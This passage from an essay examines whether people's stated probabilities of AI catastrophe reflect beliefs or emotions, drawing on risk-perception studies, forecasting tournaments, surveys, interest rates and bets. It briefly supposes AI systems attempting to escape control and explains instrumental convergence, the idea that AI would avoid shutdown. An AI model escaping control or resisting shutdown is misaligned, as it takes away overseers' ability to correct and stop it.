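People who hear that governments have spent billions on a remedy may raise their estimates of the danger because they assume the governments know something. Both halves of the sample should therefore read about the same costly remedy, tested against the same number of attempts by AI systems to escape control. One half reads that it stopped nearly all of the attempts, and the other that it stopped hardly any. If low estimates are a defence against fear, the first group should give a higher chance of catastrophe without the remedy than the second, whereas the groups should agree if low estimates are beliefs.

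The researchers would identify low estimators from an answer given some weeks before. They would then have to compare the two groups' new answers with each other rather than with the earlier ones, because people chosen for very low answers will tend to give higher ones next time, if only by chance. If the log odds in each group have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a doubling of the odds would take roughly 130 low estimators per group.

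The remedy should not be one that respondents dislike for other reasons. Someone who says 0.1% because she opposes regulation may well admit more danger when the remedy is an engineering fix, in which case her motive was political rather than fear. Varying the type of remedy would reveal such cases.

The same test can apply to people who give high estimates. Carla writes 10% because she wants somebody to act, so news that somebody has acted successfully should lower even her estimate for a world without the remedy, while Anna's should stay the same. Good news about AI could also lower people's estimates through the affect heuristic.

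### Reading motives into other people's numbers

The main objection is that anybody can explain away a low estimate as denial, however the estimator responds. Calm can be read as suppressed fear, and anger as a defence, since Witte counts angry protest as a way of controlling fear. Detailed arguments can be dismissed because the coffee drinkers had them too. Witte's model allows this because it predicts denial only past the point where the threat seems greater than the remedy, and she wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet explored that point. A researcher who locates it afterwards can fit the model to any behaviour. Witte also treats public indifference to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as a sincere belief that it is harmless, but suggests that a reactor's neighbours who see no danger may be in denial. She bases this distinction on how dreadful the hazard is, without having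 measured anything about the people.

According to terror management theory, people who think about death cling to their view of the world. Among people who work on AI safety, that view often includes a high P(doom), so the theory could explain their 10% as easily as it explains Dennis's 0.5%. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory only to the public, and suggest that people in AI safety are unusually able to face messages about death.

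It is fair to infer a motive for a low estimate only from a test that could have shown the motive was absent. Someone must say beforehand which result would show this, and that result must be a real possibility. The remedy test qualifies because an estimate that reflects a belief will stay the same. Sherman and colleagues' experiment also qualifies, since the coffee drinkers could have given the same answers after either questionnaire. Being calm or angry, or working for a chip company, does not qualify. By this rule, nobody has yet shown that Jensen Huang's "virtually no chance" is a defence against fear, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown that high expert estimates reflect how much the experts worry.

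The rule will miss some people who are in denial, because Huang cannot read both versions of the news, and a difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member. Listeners will have to judge these people's figures by the reasons they give.

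## Whether experts' estimates carry less feeling than the public's

Few listeners can check a speaker's motives, so many go by credentials. A stated 10% chance of catastrophe sounds like a considered belief when it comes from an AI researcher, but like fear when it comes from someone who has just watched a frightening film. This assumes that expertise removes feeling from judgments of risk, an idea that gets much of its credibility from one study from the 1970s.

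### Ratings and death counts

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), members of the Active Club (a business club), students, and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item.

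The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items and compared them with each group's ratings. The last column is the squared correlation.

| Group | Correlation between ratings and annual deaths | Share of variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 | 85% |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 | 38% |
| Active Club | 0.56 | 31% |
| Students | 0.50 | 25% |

The experts' ratings followed the death counts so closely that the researchers thought the experts simply meant annual deaths by "risk". Lay people seemed to mean more than that. The students' and League members' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95) from how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one, how much they dreaded the hazard, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or to any of the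 eight other characteristics studied, such as whether people face the hazard voluntarily.

The groups disagreed sharply about nuclear power. League members and students expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than any of the other 29 items, but they rated it the riskiest because they were thinking of a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. An official American study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately, and that the chance of such an accident in any year was about one in two million.

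This difference may partly be one between calm experts and a fearful public, but people who count a possible catastrophe as part of "risk" may also be using the word differently. The correlations also don't show whether the ratings were at the right level. An expert who exaggerated every death rate tenfold would still have a perfect correlation with the true rates. A P(doom) is a single figure with no list of other hazards to rank it against, so only its level matters.

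### Fifteen experts

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic traits associated with risk judgments. For example, men tend to rate hazards as less risky than women do, so a mostly male panel of specialists would probably give lower ratings than a mixed sample even if its members had no special knowledge.

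The 15 experts of 1979 were also a mixed group, and nobody could be an expert on all the hazards, which ranged from mountain climbing to spray cans. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tested experts more fairly in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. They asked university students and underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, to estimate the frequencies of lethal events instead of rating their "risk". The underwriters did better on several measures, but not by much. Both groups were quite good at ranking the events by likelihood, and both overestimated the chance of dying from them. Wright and colleagues questioned whether it is sensible to assume that expert risk assessors are better at judging magnitudes.

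An underwriter who overestimates the chance of dying from some illness is probably not frightened of it, so an expert's estimate can be too high even if the expert isn't worried. If AI researchers are like underwriters, their opinion that AI is more likely than an asteroid to end humanity deserves more trust than their 5% estimate of the chance that AI will.

Lennart Sjöberg went further than Rowe and Wright and called the idea that experts judge risk simply by counting deaths an urban legend. He found that specialists in nuclear waste rated its risks much lower than the public did, but that much the same characteristics predicted both groups' ratings. The specialists may have given lower ratings because they knew more. They may also have chosen the work because they never thought it dangerous, or come to like the technology they worked on.

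### What toxicologists feel about chemicals

Slovic himself later found signs of feeling in experts' judgments. In 1992 he and two colleagues published a survey of the American public and members of the Society of Toxicology. The toxicologists' views differed greatly from the public's, but those who worked in industry thought chemicals less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Toxicologists also disagreed sharply over whether animal experiments can predict harm to humans.

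An employer can influence an expert's opinion without causing fear. Toxicologists who think chemicals are safe may prefer jobs in industry, and those who take such jobs may find it awkward to think otherwise. Either way, a listener who knows only that the speaker is a toxicologist is missing part of the explanation for her answer.

Slovic and other colleagues tested for feeling more directly in a survey of British toxicologists. They asked 97 toxicologists to give quick, intuitive ratings of 30 chemicals, such as benzene and aspirin, on a scale from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk from a tiny exposure to each chemical, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At such doses the risks should all be close to zero, but 95 of the 97 gave higher risks to the chemicals they had rated as worse. The median correlation between a toxicologist's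 good-bad ratings and risk judgments was −0.50.

Sjöberg's objection applies here too, since calling benzene bad may express an opinion and not a feeling. A toxicologist might also have a reason for her answers, if she suspects that regulators set their thresholds too high for the nastiest chemicals. Even so, the toxicologists' answers are the clearest evidence that specialists judge risks in their own field partly by whether they like what they are judging. The 1979 study could hardly have detected this, because its experts could rely on death counts, which don't exist for a hundredth of a harmful dose.

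### The 2022 tournament

There is no death count for AI extinction either, and AI specialists disagree widely about how likely it is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put it below 1%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than 9,800, so at least one of these experienced researchers is badly wrong.

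The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran from June to October, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded good reasoning and, on questions that would take decades to settle, accurate predictions of one another's forecasts. The AI experts' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

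Narayanan and Kapoor took this gap as a sign of how much each group worries about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed instead that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The forecasts provide some support for his explanation. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction rose more than fourfold, to about 1%.

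Other participants described influences unrelated to worry. One recalled a team member who believed humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world. Another, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought people were reluctant to go above the 10% in the background documents for fear of looking crazier than the best-known pessimists. Those documents listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. A few complained that many participants made little effort, and one had seen people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

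The experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts often gave risk estimates about a tenth as high as those of experts as a whole. They may have been less swayed by alarm, or they may have paid closer attention to what others thought and so deferred more to the superforecasters, whose estimates were low.

The participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute has since scored the questions that have come due and found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. For example, the superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

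This is a good reason to raise a low estimate of extinction that relied on AI progressing slowly, but it doesn't show that 3% is right. Forecasts of slow progress can be proved wrong within three years, while no event before 2100 can show that a 3% chance of extinction was too high, so early results will tend to count against the sceptics. The scores also can't show whether either group's estimates reflected worry, because a calm person who misjudges the pace of AI and a person who dislikes thinking about it would both have bet against the gold medal.

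In 2023 the institute tried to find out what caused the disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimates much. The answer to the best question they found that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

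But the two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. People who could not bear to think about an AI disaster would be unlikely to have said 30%. Different views about how soon the danger will come explain these answers better than a difference in temperament, although a danger centuries away is easier to admit.

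### Knowing the arguments

Experts may also disagree because some of them have never come across the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown.

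The more familiar people were with this idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable. Of those who knew it well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But a correlation of −0.23 leaves about 95% of the variation in people's answers unexplained, and worry about AI could instead lead people to read the research. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know these terms from their work, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The safety researchers rated the claim that the risks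 are overstated at 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics rated it at 3.27.

Field also tested whether emotional writing sways experts. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random. One was a vivid account of the near future, which Field picked for its emotional force, and another was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. People responded similarly to these two. Only 87 people got beyond this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

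The experts' opinions also changed little after they read a reasoned argument by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, even though they found it the most convincing of the four. They seem to resist short texts of every kind, so the result doesn't show that they resist emotion in particular.

### Who ends up in the room

A group of experts can have a high median because of who joins it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, and one person answered 95%. The question covered all causes, not only AI. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant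 chance of disempowerment.

People who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of preventing it, and this alone can produce a high median estimate among those who do. Suppose that 1,000 specialists have all thought calmly about AI and report their beliefs accurately, and that 100 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and 900 put it at 1%. If half of the first group and one in a hundred of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 50 people who say 25% and 9 who say 1%. The median in the field will be 25% and the mean about 21%, while among all 1,000 specialists the median is 1% and the mean 3.4%.

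Selection probably affected the tournament as well. Of its experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection can also lower estimates, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it. A survey of engineers at AI companies leaves out anyone who avoided or quit those jobs for that reason.

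Feeling may still influence who goes to work on AI. If anxious people are drawn to AI safety, a high median estimate in that field would partly reflect their temperament, as would a low median at AI companies if enthusiasts are drawn to them. The summit's organisers could check for this by asking people what they believed before they entered the field, though people tend to remember their old beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were.

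### Newcomers and experts after the same talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. After he had talked for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, asking for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people.

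The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* divides the audience by how much people said they had heard of the arguments before that day:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
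| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most of the arguments in the talk were new only to the newcomers. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again, so perfectly calm people would produce the same pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the talk frightened the newcomers but not the experts. Nor does it show that the experts were less worried, because estimates before the event did not differ significantly with exposure.

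The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. Lerner and Keltner's work on emotion slightly supports this interpretation, because they argue that fear makes people feel less certain. But a persuasive speaker can raise both confidence and probability estimates whether or not he is right, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher figures after the talk.

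Only ten people described themselves as experts. If each had been as likely to raise their estimate as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten would have raised theirs. Two lowered their estimates, which is far too few to show that experts found the counterarguments stronger.

### Experts who like AI

The comparison above is based only on worry, which can raise an estimate. Many AI researchers are fond of their subject, and that fondness can lower their estimates.

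*Charting the AI perception gap* is a study by researchers at RWTH Aachen University, published in *AI & Society* in April 2026. The researchers asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on AI to rate 71 scenarios, in fields from health care to warfare, on how likely, risky and useful each was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts thought the scenarios were likelier, less risky, more useful and better than the public did. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

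These ratings could come from experts judging AI by their favourable feelings about it, as the affect heuristic holds, or from their knowing more than the public about what AI can do and how to make it safe. It is similarly unclear whether feeling or knowledge explains the judgments of Slovic's industry toxicologists. The Aachen researchers asked for ratings of risk, not the chance of extinction, and an expert could be pleased about AI in hospitals and still give a 10% chance of extinction when asked about superintelligence.

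"Experts" can therefore mean very different people. Those who attended the 2026 summit had devoted themselves to working on a danger, while the Aachen experts mostly looked forward to AI's arrival. If a survey pools both groups, one group's enthusiasm may offset the other's worry, producing a moderate average that looks dispassionate.

### Hasty answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" and that he didn't think most people who answer such surveys perform "a careful risk analysis". Nobody asks them to back up their predictions, either. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it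 because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do.

If researchers do read the question as asking how much to worry, some of them will answer that question, as Carla did. But Dietterich had refused to take the survey he was describing, so he could only guess how others chose their answers. His main complaint is also about carelessness rather than feeling. A researcher with two minutes to spare may pick 5% because it is small and round.

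The tournament experts had months to make their estimates and had to write down their reasons. They still arrived at 3% for extinction, not far below the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, which also counted permanent disempowerment. So haste probably doesn't explain much of the 5%. A critic could answer that the tournament experts took their figure from the list of earlier estimates they were given, and nobody can rule that out without rerunning the tournament with a different list.

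### Expertise without feedback

Underwriters learn from claims when their estimates are wrong, and the risk assessors of 1979 could compare their impressions with mortality statistics. Such experts make somewhat smaller errors than the public, at least for hazards where someone counts the victims, and a feeling that misled them would eventually lose them money or embarrass them.

AI researchers get no such feedback about extinction, so if fear or enthusiasm skewed an estimate in 2015, it may still be skewed now. It is unknown whether feeling influences experts' estimates less than the public's, because the surveys compare how high the estimates are, and an estimate's size doesn't show what produced it.

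The toxicologists' exercise could be adapted to test this in AI specialists. Researchers would ask them to rate 30 kinds of AI system quickly from bad to good, including face recognition, chess programs and chatbots. The specialists would then estimate the chance that each one would kill somebody if a single copy ran for one day on a computer with no connection to anything. Every answer should be close to zero. If the specialists gave higher chances to the systems they disliked, they would be judging risk partly by feeling, and their figures for extinction would deserve some suspicion too. A sample of the public should also do the exercise, since only a weaker link between dislike and estimated risk among the specialists would show that expertise had reduced the influence of feeling.

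## Whether people act on the probabilities they state

Carla can make her answers look like beliefs by keeping them consistent, but acting on a probability she doesn't believe is harder because it costs her money. If Anna really thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years, she should value anything that arrives later a little less, and her decisions about pensions and loans should reflect that.

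The effect is smaller than it sounds. Anna's 10% is about 1% a year, and if that risk continues, she has a 26% chance of dying before her pension starts in thirty years. This reduces the expected value of her pension about as much as a 1% annual fee on her savings would, and many people pay such a fee without noticing. A sincere 10% therefore doesn't imply that she would empty her bank account and travel the world.

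### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Economists looked for this effect during the Cold War, when many Americans told pollsters that a world war was likely. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that people save less when the threat grows because they plan for a shorter future. He added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving in the post-war United States. One measure he tried was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. Saving was lower when the threat was greater.

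This is weak evidence by itself. The clock had moved only about a dozen times since 1947, and many other things that affect saving, such as inflation and public pensions, changed over the same years. The clock also reflects the *Bulletin*'s view, which ordinary savers may not share.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty OECD countries between 1981 and 1984, using Gallup surveys of how likely people thought a world war was. Holding other causes of saving constant, a 10% increase in the share of people who thought war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. If the 10% means ten percentage points, and only the newly pessimistic people changed their behaviour, each of them would have to cut their saving by about 41% of an average income, and hardly anyone saves that much. Either many people who didn't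 cross the survey's threshold also became more pessimistic, or something else about these countries explains much of the link. The United States, for example, had unusually high expectations of war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrial world, and a single country can have a large effect on a sample of twenty.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) re-examined the claim using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990, which avoids the problems of comparing whole countries. People who professed more fear about the likelihood of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. They also scored lower on changes in saving and on plans to save. The link remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

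The results of the three studies agree, so people's answers about nuclear war were probably not empty talk. But the measure "fear about the likelihood" combines worry and probability. A frightened person who thought war unlikely might also have spent more, and the measure does not distinguish her from a calm person who expected war.

The size of some stated probabilities also casts doubt on them. Russett and Slemrod cite a Gallup poll from the end of 1983 in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, which is equivalent to an annual chance of at least 6.7%. Someone who believed this and expected to lose everything in the war should have treated her savings as if they shrank by that much each year, yet American households kept saving. Some respondents may have expected to survive the war, and others probably didn't mean 50%.

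### What interest rates imply about extinction

If many savers expected AI to kill everyone, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

Suppose a saver gives up one dollar of spending today to get 1 + r dollars next year. Let β be her patience, so that 0.99 means she values next year's spending 1% less than this year's, and let δ be the probability that she is alive next year. If her spending would be the same in both years, saving is just worthwhile when

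βδ(1 + r) = 1

Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 + r) is close to r when r is small gives

r ≈ −ln β − ln δ

With β at 0.99 and no danger of extinction, r is about 1%. If there is a 1% yearly chance of extinction, δ falls to 0.99, and the second term adds −ln 0.99, or 0.01005. The real interest rate therefore rises by about one percentage point, to 2%. (Chow and his colleagues at one point define δ as the probability of death, but their formula works only if it is the probability of survival.)

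The same step converts any stated probability into an interest rate, assuming that every saver believes the figure and the yearly risk is constant:

| Stated probability | Yearly risk | Added to the real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in a hundred years (AI researchers' median in 2023) | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| 10% in ten years (Hubinger's floor) | 1.05% | 1.05 points |
| 50% in ten years (Irving, if he meant the next decade) | 6.7% | 6.9 points |
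| 70% in three years (Williams) | 33% | 40 points |

Chow and his colleagues noted in their original post that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the markets were badly wrong. Interest rates clearly don't reflect Williams's view. It would be hard to tell from them whether savers share the AI researchers' median, because no one could detect the twentieth of a percentage point it implies. Even the full point that Hubinger's figure implies would be hard to separate from everything else that moves interest rates.

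The fuller formula has two more terms:

r = −ln β − ln δ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, σ is how readily people shift spending from one year to another, and Var is the uncertainty about growth. If σ is 1, growth of 30% a year adds 30 percentage points to the interest rate, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. A high interest rate could therefore mean that savers expect AI to make them rich, so it is weak evidence that they expect extinction unless researchers can rule out that explanation.

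Uncertainty about growth has the opposite effect. If the standard deviation of growth is 14 percentage points, Var is about 0.02 and the last term subtracts one percentage point, which cancels the effect of a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Someone who fears that AI will take her job has a reason to save more, even if her fear that it will kill her is a reason to save less.

Several objections apply only to the growth term. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and his colleagues concede that new kinds of goods could keep people eager for more money however rich they became, in which case expected extinction would still raise rates but expected growth would not. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates, but for extinction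 they rely on theory and earlier research on mortality and saving.

The extinction term can affect interest rates only if savers or traders in financial markets consider the risk of extinction, whatever people tell pollsters. If only traders do, rates can rise without any change in how ordinary people behave.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason interest rates might rise. In its model, AI takes over paid work, and the income goes to households in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives. Competition for that wealth could by itself raise one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. A future rise in rates would therefore not show that people who state a 10% chance of catastrophe are right. Low rates are evidence only against large yearly risks.

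### Betting on the end of the world

A bet could test one person's figure instead of the whole market's. An ordinary bet on extinction fails because the worried person could never collect her winnings, so the doubter pays her now, and she pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date.

In the best-known example, from 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

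If the worried person receives A now and owes B later, and interest and impatience don't matter, she gains on average when the chance of extinction is greater than

1 − A/B

For $100 and $200 that is 50%, ignoring interest. But money that earns 5.5% a year after inflation doubles in thirteen years, and American shares have earned more than that over long periods. The bet is therefore a loan on fairly ordinary terms, and somebody who put the $100 into shares could reasonably expect to come out ahead even if she thought extinction impossible. So the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought doom more likely than not.

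Suppose someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years receives $100 now and makes a repayment only if no catastrophe occurs by then. Ignoring interest, the break-even repayment is $111. Ten years' interest on an ordinary investment would more than cover the extra $11, so accepting these terms reveals little about whether the person believes the estimate. Publicity matters more than the money at these stakes, since a worried person who accepts the bet looks sincere and one who refuses looks like a fraud. A person could therefore accept the bet just to look sincere, for about the price of a dinner.

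Larger stakes would reveal more but bring other problems. The doubter has to trust the worried person to repay a large sum years later, even though she gains from the bet only by spending the doubter's money before the catastrophe. A cautious person who sincerely puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% may decline, since she thinks there is a 90% chance she will have to repay.

### What 53% of Americans meant

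The Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 American adults in late October 2025 asked how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20% answered "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely" (53% in total, after rounding). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, argues that if people held this belief as a conviction, they would sign petitions, boycott companies or vote on the issue, but that they instead go to work and use chatbots. In the Yahoo/YouGov sample, 58% had tried chatbots, and 85% of those users had found them helpful.

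Most of this behaviour is compatible with a sincere answer. A person who gave up using a chatbot would lose some convenience and have almost no effect on the chance of extinction. The question also had no deadline, and someone who expects machines to destroy humanity in three hundred years has no reason to change her pension, job or holiday plans.

SmarterArticles' other evidence is even weaker. It cites a February 2026 march that drew about 300 people, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest yet about AI safety. But the march was in London, and the 53% were Americans. The essay also points out that AI was not among the sixteen domestic worries Gallup asked Americans about in March 2026. Gallup chose the list, so respondents had no chance to rate AI.

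The poll itself contains better reasons for doubt. Majorities of 53% to 64% called each of its five predictions about AI likely, although some of the predictions are hard to reconcile. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it, so at least 24% must have called both likely. A person can reconcile the two, but it seems more probable that many respondents were agreeing with whatever sounded plausible. The grid also had no "not sure" column, though 13% chose that answer when the same survey asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or negative. Only 47% answered "mostly negative" to that question, so at least 6% of adults thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not describe its effect as mostly negative.

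These patterns make the 53% a poor measure of what Americans expect. They would be just as visible if everyone in the sample had joined a protest march the previous weekend, so they don't show whether people act on the probabilities they state.

### When action follows worry

Behavior is also an unreliable test because worry can affect it independently of judged probability. Loewenstein and his colleagues' risk-as-feelings hypothesis predicts this, and a study of influenza vaccination published in 2007 supports it. Neil Weinstein and his colleagues questioned students and staff at three American universities before the vaccine became available, then asked them early the next year whether they had been vaccinated. How much people felt at risk predicted vaccination better than how likely they thought infection was.

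This makes it easy to misjudge both Carla and the calm researcher who has said 20% for ten years. Carla signs petitions and goes to marches because she is frightened, so she seems to believe her 10% when she doesn't. The researcher does neither, so he seems not to believe his 20%, although he does. A listener who judges sincerity by visible effort will tend to pick out worried people, whether or not they believe the probabilities they state.

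Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that some people in the field were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property, according to SmarterArticles. A house in the country would not protect its owner from an AI that kills everyone. People who buy one may expect a smaller disaster, such as a collapse of public order, or they may be frightened and want to do something. Neither explanation supports a particular probability of extinction, although such an expensive purchase shows that they are worried about something.

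Inaction can also be rational. The benefit of acting depends on how much the action lowers the chance of catastrophe, however high that chance is. Suppose that joining a march lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, and that a woman values her own life at $10 million. The march is worth a tenth of a cent to her, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. If she valued all eight billion lives equally, it would be worth $8 million, but few people act on that reasoning for any cause. We can therefore learn something about her altruism or her faith in marches from her staying at home, but almost nothing about how likely she thinks extinction is.

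### Decisions with the probabilities supplied

Even people who know the probabilities can fail to act on them. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Each person divided $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. They knew the chance of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance.

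Because humanity has to survive every risk, its overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Money therefore does more good where survival is less likely. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. The best plan gives priority to risks with a low value of

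chance of survival / increase in that chance from spending the whole budget

The participants spread their money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 (everything on one risk) to 1.10 (equal shares), their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce. But in the first experiment, with 783 people, the chance of survival influenced their decisions only about a quarter as much as the best allocations required. Describing the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did stating how many times larger the full budget would make each chance of survival.

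The money was imaginary and the best plan is counterintuitive, so people might do better with their own savings. Still, the results make people's actions weaker evidence of what they believe. Someone whose spending doesn't fit her stated probability may believe the number but not know how it should affect her spending.

Even if people decided perfectly, their charitable donations would reveal little about the probabilities they believe, because where they should give depends mostly on what they think money can achieve. Take a donor who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from AI and 1% from pandemics. Humanity's chances of surviving them are then 90% and 99%, a ratio of 1.1. By Elga and colleagues' rule, she should give everything to preventing pandemics if her money would remove more than 1.1 times as many percentage points of risk there as it would from AI.

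### Which decisions tell beliefs from worry

The best test of whether people act on a stated probability of extinction is a decision that involves little emotion, is about money and is easy to change, such as how much to contribute to a pension. A pension form doesn't bring rogue machines to mind, so worry is less likely to drive the answer. Researchers can calculate how much a given credence should change the contribution, which they cannot do for a march or a resignation. Changing it takes a few minutes, so a person who leaves it alone cannot say the change was too hard, as she could about moving house or finding a new career. She also benefits from the change herself, so she has a reason to make it even though one person can do nothing to prevent extinction.

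Researchers could also offer people a choice between $100 now and a larger sum in ten years, and find the smallest sum for which they would wait. Apart from impatience and interest, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by then at 10% should ask for $111, and someone who puts it at 70% should ask for $333. Impatience varies so much that one person's answer would be weak evidence. But if the stated probabilities are credences, the sums in a large sample should rise with stated probability among equally worried people. If the sums rise only with worry, or with neither, the percentages have little to do with what people expect.

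The survey would also have to ask whether respondents expect AI to make them rich or put them out of work, since both expectations affect saving. It would work best for people who state large yearly risks, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% for the whole century should behave almost exactly like someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

The same decisions can also show that people think a catastrophe is more likely than they say. A man who states 0.1% but stops paying into his pension because he doubts he will live to draw it probably believes the risk is higher.

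## Cold War estimates of nuclear war

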